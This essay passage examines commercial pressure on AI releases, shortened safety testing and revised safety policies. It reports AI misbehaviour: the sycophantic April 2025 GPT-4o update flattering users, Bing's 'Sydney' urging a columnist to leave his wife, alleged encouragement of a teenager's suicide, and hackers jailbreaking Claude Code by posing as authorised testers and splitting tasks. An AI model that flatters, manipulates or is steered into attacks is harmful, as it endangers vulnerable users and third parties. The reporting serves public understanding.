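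Altman's essay listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment, and said that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms came to outweigh the benefits. He also argued that starting early and moving slowly might be safer than starting late. If companies hold back for years while chips get cheaper and more plentiful, the first one to stop holding back can use all that hardware at once, and AI may then improve very suddenly. Researchers call the unused hardware a compute overhang.

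This reply works only if early release does not lead companies to buy many more chips. ChatGPT's success led them to do so, so the reply is much less convincing than it was in February 2023.

### Did ChatGPT speed up the race?

In one clear case, Anthropic had a model ready but held it back until after ChatGPT came out. Amodei says ChatGPT was the reason for the release. Summify's summary of the Brown interview also describes a change in the company's direction at that point. Perrigo wrote that ChatGPT set off a frenzy of hype and investment that reshaped the whole technology industry. Few people dispute that it led companies to sell chatbots sooner.

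It is much less clear how far ChatGPT brought forward the development of stronger AI. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before ChatGPT existed and planned to release it in early 2023 anyway. Brockman said that everyone who used GPT-4 inside the company knew at once that it would change the world. Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would probably have set off a similar frenzy, so ChatGPT may have started the rush only three or four months early. The most important companies also knew before ChatGPT that larger models worked better. Anthropic wrote that the computing power going into the largest models was already growing tenfold each year in the mid-2010s, and that in 2019 several of its future founders had shown how predictably larger models improve.

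AI developers may have needed money. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, that the best models of 2024 would cost around $1 billion, and that the trend pointed to something like $10 billion for the generation after that. Research budgets alone could not have covered such increases for long. A product that hundreds of millions of people wanted made it much easier to ask for such sums, and this seems the most likely way for ChatGPT to have had a lasting effect on the pace of AI. This is an inference, since no good measurement separates ChatGPT's effect from growth that was coming anyway.

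While preparing GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity of the release might affect a race. According to the GPT-4 system card, they predicted that waiting another six months, or announcing the model more quietly, would make the race less intense. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. It also wrote that recent launches had taught it how little a quiet announcement achieves when the public can easily try something new, which is probably a reference to ChatGPT. The forecasts are only informed opinion, but they show that by March 2023 OpenAI had considered the objection carefully and had been told that waiting would help.

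### Whether anyone could have foreseen the reception

OpenAI's staff did not foresee it. Some of them ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Many employees who had not worked on it, including some in safety roles, did not even notice the launch. ("Low-key research preview" soon became a joke inside the company, and people put it on laptop stickers.)

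Brockman had some reason for his low expectations, since OpenAI had to pay its 200 or so testers to use the early version. Looking back, he thought there had been signs of real demand in the details, but not in the overall picture. He also thought that having GPT-4 had misled him, because he compared GPT-3.5 with a better model while the public had nothing to compare it with. Internal use would create this disadvantage at any company whose internal models are much better than its public ones, because the people using the best models may be least able to predict how outsiders will react to a weaker one.

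Others expected more. The Decoder reported that on launch day Altman called ChatGPT an "early demo of what's possible" and predicted that talking to computers in ordinary language would become a big deal, though he did not say it would happen immediately. People who wrote about AI risk had argued since at least 2015 that companies would deploy AI systems as soon as it was profitable, even if it might be sensible to keep them confined. Cotra and Karnofsky both expected years of commercial AI before anything transformative.

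If Anthropic's leaders remember their reasons correctly, Amodei held Claude back in the summer of 2022 because he thought a public chatbot would start a race. OpenAI had a chatbot of about the same quality at the time and thought of it as a trial run. Amodei was right about the race, but too hopeful that Anthropic could prevent it by holding Claude back. Neither company seems to have foreseen the scale of public demand. Brockman was surprised that people wanted GPT-3.5, though closely related models had already been on sale for months to anyone who could write a few lines of code.

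## Commercial pressure to release, from Bing and Bard to shorter safety testing

Within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft and Google had both announced chatbots. On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, which it gave to selected testers while promising wider access within weeks. The next day, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, that could summarise search results and, according to Microsoft (2023), hold a conversation.

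Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI two weeks before it launched the Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. People Microsoft admitted to the Bing preview could use the model up to five weeks before OpenAI released it, so how long a company can hold a model back also depends on its partners.

### Bing and Bard

Google and Microsoft had different reasons to hurry. Google earned most of its money from advertising next to search results. Bing had only a few percent of the search market, so even a flawed chatbot could win Microsoft new users. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge on launch day that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

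Microsoft's preview soon had testers in 169 countries, and some of them talked to the chatbot for two hours at a stretch. In one long conversation it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Other users reported more ordinary faults. According to Fortune (2023), Bing described future events in the past tense, could not answer basic questions about what year it was, and made mistakes in financial calculations.

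Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, that trouble tended to start in sessions of 15 or more questions. The model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied users' tone. Microsoft also reported that 71 percent of ratings of Bing's AI-written answers were positive. It argued that it had to develop the product in public because "this can't be done solely in the lab".

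This is the same argument OpenAI makes for iterative deployment, but Bing supports only part of it. Microsoft could hardly have predicted how many people would want to use a search engine for entertainment. But a few employees could probably have learned how it behaved in long conversations by testing it for an afternoon.

Microsoft dealt with the embarrassment quickly and with little sacrifice, by limiting use of the chatbot instead of withdrawing it. On 17 February it limited users to 5 turns (a turn is one question and its answer) per conversation and 50 per day, as Neowin's *Bing Chat now has some hard daily and session turn limits* reported. Five days later it was raising the limits to 6 and 60, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. They later rose to 10 and 120, and Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* gave the chatbot much of the credit for Bing reaching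 100 million daily users.

A Google advertisement showed Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about 100 billion dollars in market value that day. Investors may have been reacting to the error itself or to Google trailing Microsoft. If they were reacting to Google's position, the fall gave the company a reason to release AI products faster.

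Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March, with a waiting list. The following month, Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that the manager in charge of AI governance had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard unready. The manager told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone and that senior leaders had chosen to go ahead with a limited, experimental launch.

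### Who pays for the next model

Karnofsky did not say who would pay for Magma while it waited. Real companies have had to find funding, because a leading model costs a great deal to train before it earns anything.

A company buys or rents chips, often on multi-year contracts, and pays for them with investors' money and income from the models it already sells. If that income grows quickly, investors put in more money at a higher valuation, which pays for a larger training run and gives the company a better model to sell. If the company keeps the better model inside, it still has to pay for the chips, while its customers move to competitors and its investors have to trust that the model is valuable. Delay also shortens the model's commercial life, so three extra months of testing would use up half of a six-month market lead.

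OpenAI and Anthropic mostly report their revenue as a run rate, which scales recent revenue, usually a single month's, up to a year. A fast-growing company's run rate can therefore be far higher than what it has earned in any twelve months. The following figures were unaudited when they were published, and the first comes from an unnamed source who spoke to CNBC.

| Date | Company | Figure | Basis |
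|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI | Revenue of 3.7 billion dollars and a loss of about 5 billion for 2024 | Forecast, unnamed source |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Run rate of 10 billion | The company |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Run rate above 5 billion, from about 1 billion in January | The company |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Run rate above 20 billion by the end of the year | Altman's forecast |
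| February 2026 | Anthropic | Run rate of 14 billion | The company |

With his November forecast, Altman also said OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times the income he expected. A company in that position cannot keep its best model off the market for long unless someone else covers the difference.

The large technology firms could fund their AI spending with profits from older businesses. Early in 2025, Amazon planned capital spending of about 100 billion dollars for the year, Alphabet 75 billion and Meta 60 to 65 billion. Microsoft planned to spend about 80 billion on data centres for AI in its financial year to June. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned a combined 490 to 520 billion. These figures are plans rather than audited results, and they include some spending on warehouses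 and ordinary cloud computing. Such firms could afford to leave a model unsold for a year, but their managers would have to justify the spending to shareholders.

### A week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI had spent months testing GPT-4. In the spring of 2024, it completed the Preparedness Framework tests of GPT-4o, a newer model that also handled sound and images, in a single week. The framework is OpenAI's written procedure for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and GPT-4o was the first major opportunity to apply it.

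That July, three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to finish testing in time for a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company invited employees to a launch party before the tests had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests took one week. He said a week was enough to complete them but was not the best way to do it. His team had rehearsed and had testers ready in several cities. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already checked. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and promised more time in future.

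The fallback was a sensible precaution because it let OpenAI keep its release date without releasing an alarming model. But it depended on someone noticing alarming results, and the team had warned the internal advisers who reviewed the results that they would have little time. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass and were dismayed mainly by how the company treated its new procedure.

OpenAI published the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, almost three months after launching the model. According to the card, more than 100 outside testers worked on the model from early March until late June, so some of their testing took place after the public release. Some of that later testing probably concerned features, such as voice, that OpenAI had not yet released.

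Jan Leike resigned days after the launch. He had helped lead OpenAI's team on the dangers of far more advanced AI, and he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

### DeepSeek and the shrinking lead

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests and cost much less to use, and anyone could download it. A week later DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly 600 billion dollars in market value in a day. Altman praised R1 on X, promised better models, and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

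It is hard to say which releases Altman meant. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, but he had announced on 17 January, before R1 was out, that it would ship in a couple of weeks. OpenAI's deep research tool, which searches the web and writes long reports, followed on 2 February. Its system card came out only weeks later, and Nolan and Kahn (2025) counted that delay among the industry's lapses in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Deep research is the better candidate for a rushed release, though OpenAI may have planned that date too. Altman's remark shows that he wanted people, presumably including his investors, to think OpenAI was speeding up.

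DeepSeek also shortened the lead OpenAI could expect to have. It released a comparable model to the public about four months after OpenAI first offered a preview of o1 in September 2024. Karnofsky's Magma has a lead of between six months and two years. At the end of January, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI would keep less of a lead than it had in previous years.

### From months to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave its staff and outside groups only days for safety evaluations. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. GPT-4 was tested for six months, while some testers had days to examine o3, a much stronger reasoning model. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

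The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two other complaints, both about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had said it would fine-tune models, or train them further on specialised material, to see how much they might help an expert with something like a biological weapon. The Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also often worked on a checkpoint, an unfinished version of the model, and a former technical employee called it bad practice to release a different version from the one tested.

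OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models, that automated tests had sped up the work, and that no common standard required fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The experience of METR, an outside nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, supports the sources on timing. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release in February 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported that METR also described its work on o3 as "conducted in a relatively short time" and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Hurried tests tend to make a model look weaker than it is, because testers need time to find the tools and instructions that bring out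 its best performance.

But the contrast between six months and a few days exaggerates the change. OpenAI had used part of GPT-4's long wait to prepare its infrastructure, and many of the tests were new then. By 2025 it could also improve its reasoning models without a major new training run, so releases came more often and each could be a smaller step. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, neither model reached the level at which the company requires special safeguards before release. The shorter tests left less time to notice a catastrophically dangerous model, but no evidence has emerged that they let one through.

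### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Anyone could use it for free that day, according to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published nothing about its safety tests. In July 2023, Google had promised the White House a report on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. It made similar promises through the G7 later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

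Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the company considered the release "experimental". Two weeks later, Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). A model card is similar to a system card but usually shorter. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson calling any suggestion of broken commitments "inaccurate". Google published the longer report in late June.

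Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought Google might not have finished its safety tests when it released the model, or might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until all its users had access. Google had said that it tested the model before release, but without the results, nobody outside the company could check which explanation was right.

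That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that PauseAI published. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that their requests included defining deployment as the moment the public gains access to a model. If a company can release a model to the public and still call it a preview, it can indefinitely postpone any duty that begins with deployment. Google answered that it was keeping its promises and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had been among its testers, but TIME reported that the institute had not had the model before its release.

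Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because stronger models already existed. Writing such a report costs very little compared with training the model, but delaying release by three weeks to wait for it would have shortened the lead Google was advertising by three weeks.

### Promises that depend on competitors

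All these commitments were voluntary. OpenAI rewrote its own on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report and one day before it released o3. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open up new routes. Before lowering its safeguards at either level, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has developed or released such a system without similar protection. It may then go ahead only if:

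- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it admits publicly that it is making the change;
- it keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasoned that its safeguards do less good once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is true but incomplete, and the three conditions are stricter than some press summaries suggested. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. It would also need to know a good deal about the competitor's safeguards, and Google had just shown how little a competitor might publish. If each careful company only has to be slightly more careful than the least careful one, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Kahn and Nolan found that some experts praised OpenAI's openness while others were alarmed.

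Anthropic made a larger change to its safety policy. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include that promise.

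Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. One of its executives told TIME, in a remark Semafor quoted, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

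In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons:

- Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results.
- Governments had moved more slowly on safety than it had hoped, and had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
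- Some of the safeguards that later models would need were beyond any one company. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is taking strong precautions. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

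This makes Karnofsky's inaction risk part of company policy, and he had joined Anthropic in 2025. Magma, the hypothetical company in his plan, also used its lead to make time for safety work, so the first of the two promises fits the 2022 plan well. But Karnofsky assumed that Magma had a lead. A real policy also has to cover the case in which several companies are close together and some are careless, and Anthropic no longer promises to wait in that case.

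Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting this early. It could have kept the old wording and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it said it rejected that option because it would betray the policy's purpose. It also said the old policy had pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, which it put into use in May 2025 at reasonable cost. But a promise to pause matters most when a company would lose the most by pausing, which is when competitors are close behind, and the revision removed the promise for those circumstances. The revision came twelve days after Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. No evidence shows that investors asked for the change, but they had paid that price expecting the company to keep going. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept the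 appendix on competitors.

### A company with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and led its team on advanced AI with Leike, left in May 2024, the day after the GPT-4o launch. In June he started Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders said that their only product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They said they would sell nothing until it was ready, so that short-term commercial pressure could not affect their work.

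SSI raised 1 billion dollars that September. Gross told Reuters that the company wanted investors who accepted that it would spend a couple of years on research before bringing anything to market. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that SSI had raised a further 2 billion at a valuation of 32 billion. Some investors are evidently willing to wait, at least for a scientist as famous as Sutskever. But SSI's total funding by late 2025 was about a tenth of what Anthropic raised in that single round the following February.

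In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that larger companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and spend heavily on engineers and sales staff, so their advantage in resources for research is smaller than it looks. He still liked being out of the daily competition, which he thought forces companies into difficult trade-offs.

He was less sure than before about selling nothing until superintelligence was built. He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time to build, and because he now saw much more value in letting the world see powerful AI as it develops. He thought people find such systems hard to imagine, and that using one has far more effect than reading an essay about them. He also pointed out that aeroplanes became safer because engineers studied crashes and corrected the causes. Even if SSI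 went straight for superintelligence, he expected to release it gradually.

Altman had argued much the same in February 2023. The argument carries more weight coming from Sutskever, who had no product to defend and had built his company around avoiding the market. SSI had sold nothing by then, 14 months after its first big funding round, which shows that some investors will wait more than a year. SSI had not yet produced any public evidence on whether a company that waits ends up with safer AI.

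### When caution is good business

Companies sometimes hold a product back because releasing it would be bad for business. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT existed, but did not offer it to the general public as a product. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told a staff meeting in December 2022 that the company ran a much greater reputational risk than a start-up because people expect correct answers from a search engine. But ChatGPT threatened Google's main business, and Google announced Bard less than two months later despite the risk to its reputation.

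OpenAI has also delayed launches. In June 2024 it postponed GPT-4o's new voice feature by a month, partly to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content. In July 2025 it postponed a model that anyone could download, to run more safety tests. Altman said OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. The model was released in early August. A company has much less reason to delay a chatbot, because it can fix one after release, as Microsoft did with Bing.

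Business customers also push AI companies to be careful. A bank that builds a model into its service doesn't want the model to insult people or invent account balances, and it can switch to another provider if that happens. But this mostly gives AI companies a reason to improve day-to-day behaviour, the first of Cotra's two kinds of safety. If a company delays a release by three months to work on the second kind, its customers will see little benefit.

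## What mass use revealed: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Microsoft said in 2023 that nobody could develop a product like the Bing chatbot solely in the lab, and OpenAI makes a similar argument for iterative deployment. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is a good test of that argument because OpenAI later explained in unusual detail how it had checked the update and what it had missed. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. It encouraged some users' doubts and anger and urged others to act on impulse.

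### What changed in training

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model a year earlier. For each update, staff try many small training changes separately, combine the promising ones in a single model, and then test that model.

The training works much as it did for the first ChatGPT, with several reward signals scoring the model's replies. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. For the April update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

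OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. One involved memory, the details ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

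Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophancy as a model seeking human approval, sometimes by exploiting quirks in the people who judge its answers. Cotra predicted in 2022 that training on human judgement would reward this. But she was thinking of a model that understood what it was doing, and nothing suggests that GPT-4o did.

### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it to everyone:

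- Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation. The results were generally good, but no test used to approve launches measured sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model. They also covered high-stakes questions, for instance about suicide or health. OpenAI had some tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.
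- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new model and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model felt slightly off. None of them formally reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style.

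OpenAI then had to choose between good numbers and a few colleagues' unease. It launched the update, and afterwards called that "the wrong call".

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the flattery because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. A trial with a hundred times as many people would probably have produced the same result with more confidence. The flattery was also common enough for a handful of employees to sense it, so OpenAI did not need hundreds of millions of users to find it.

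The episode therefore supports public testing less than it first seems to. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models already discouraged it. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but nobody had turned that work into a test that a new model had to pass. Public use mainly produced complaints that managers could not attribute to a few testers' taste.

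### The withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, users' feedback and the company's own monitoring had shown that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

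OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several personalities. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Willison (2025) found this explanation "relatively thin", but he compared the longer one that followed to the reports good engineers write after a service fails.

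OpenAI made more substantial promises in the longer account. It would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on testers' impressions even if the A/B results looked good, the opposite of what it had done in April. For some updates, volunteers would try the model before everyone else. The company also admitted that it had not proactively announced the April update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had not described the changes in enough detail.

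These changes are sensible, and OpenAI might not have made them without the embarrassment. But most of them concern what the company does before release, and the public reaction showed that OpenAI should have listened to its own staff.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

Public use has a much clearer advantage when a fault is rare. If a chatbot does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 conversations, and testers hold 5,000 conversations with it, their chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^5,000, or about 5 percent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025. If the faulty chatbot had that many users, and each held one conversation a week, the fault would appear about 8,000 times a week.

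Testers would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. That is a lot for a team of specialists, but 3,000 employees who each started ten conversations a day would reach that number in two working weeks. A large company that uses its own model heavily could find many one-in-100,000 faults before release. It would be much less likely to find a fault that occurs once in 100 million conversations.

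This calculation assumes that faults occur at random, and many do not. A chatbot may behave well with nearly everyone and badly with a person who has not slept for three days and has been talking to it about the same conspiracy for a month. If no employee uses it that way, internal use will not reveal the fault, however many conversations the staff have. This is probably the best argument for public use as a way to learn about a model, because the public includes people the company would not think to imitate.

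A user whom a chatbot has talked into a delusion is unlikely to report a malfunction, so the company also has to search for such conversations automatically. If its detector catches all 8,000 faulty conversations but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, it will produce about 800,000 false alarms, and only about one in a hundred flagged conversations will contain the fault.

### How many users showed signs of distress

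OpenAI faced this problem when it tried to count users in distress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated the percentages of users who showed possible signs of distress in a given week. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
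| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows cannot be added up, because one person can show more than one kind of sign. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Such conversations are so rare that a small change in how the company detects them can greatly change the result. The company also accepted some false positives to miss fewer real cases. The post gave no error rate for the detector.

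OpenAI's estimates count people whose messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency, whatever they had come to ChatGPT for, not people with a diagnosis. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* wrongly described the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT. The figures don't show whether the chatbot makes people worse, because they don't compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

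OpenAI published the estimates along with an update to GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the work, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's answers. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards were 65 to 80 percent less common than with the August version. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found that it gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers, depending on the subject. They agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether an answer was acceptable.

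On OpenAI's own automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the new model met the company's standards 92 percent of the time, against 27 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI explained in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that it had built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The error rates are therefore much higher than in ordinary use, and the 27 percent does not mean that the older model failed most distressed users.

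Even so, this is better evidence for public use than the April update. OpenAI used real conversations to identify the kinds of distress it had to deal with, and it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. It could hardly have learned from its own employees how common these conversations were. In May it had said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so the uses had changed after release. But the new tests came almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and a psychiatrist could have told the company in 2022 that some of its users would be suicidal.

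### The Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement from the family's side, the parents allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his plans and gave him detailed instructions. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had tested for catastrophic risks in one week.

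In its answer to the court that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes another part of the filing, in which OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product.

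Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before the flattering update, so the update played no part in his death. When OpenAI withdrew it, users went back to an earlier version of the same model he had been using. If the family's allegations are true, the public outcry in April led OpenAI to fix an obvious fault but not a more dangerous one. The flattery annoyed many people at once, whereas Adam's conversations with the model were private, and his parents have said they learned of them only after he died.

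No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the Raines' case with eleven others against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. The motion for coordination described eight of the cases, of which five concern deaths and two concern minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By August the proceedings had reached the selection of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In April, a federal judge had refused to pause a separate suit over two deaths because the state cases would not settle all of its claims, a procedural ruling that did not address fault, according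 to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

State governments have since sued OpenAI as well, Florida in June 2026 and the attorneys general of eight more states on 14 October. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also accuse it of rushing releases without enough safety testing, and they cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it wanted users to become dependent. These claims are unproven too.

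OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. That was more than nine months after it withdrew the April update.

### Attackers among the customers

Wide access also shows a company how people will try to misuse a model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations around the world. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers got past the model's safeguards by pretending to do authorised security testing and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though it sometimes made up results. A few of the break-ins succeeded.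 Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, closed the accounts and warned the affected organisations.

Anthropic would never have learned this from employees using Claude for their own work. Specialists paid to attack the model might have thought of the same disguise, but they could not have told the company that a government would try it, or how far it would get. Outsiders could not verify much of this because Anthropic published few technical details.

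Anthropic could discover the campaign because Claude ran on servers where the company could watch for abuse. If the hackers had used a downloaded model, no developer would have seen anything. But by selling Claude Code widely, Anthropic had also helped to create the danger it discovered. If it had supplied the tool only to vetted organisations, the hackers would have had to steal an account or use another model.

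### What people take from these cases

Supporters of early release say companies should find faults while their models are still weak. GPT-4o could flatter someone into a bad decision, but it could not do much on its own, and OpenAI withdrew the April update within days. The company learned that it had given approval ratings more weight than its testers' judgment. Discovering this mistake with a model that ran laboratories or managed other AI systems would be much worse. Supporters can also say that a company that tested only on its own staff would later have released a stronger model to the same vulnerable people while knowing less about them.

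Critics answer that users are harmed while the company learns these lessons. People who opened ChatGPT on 25 April had not volunteered for a trial, and by OpenAI's own account its release notes did not tell them enough about the changes. This objection is strongest where OpenAI could have learned the same thing another way, as it mostly could have with the April update. It is weaker for the distress estimates, which required a very large and varied group of users.

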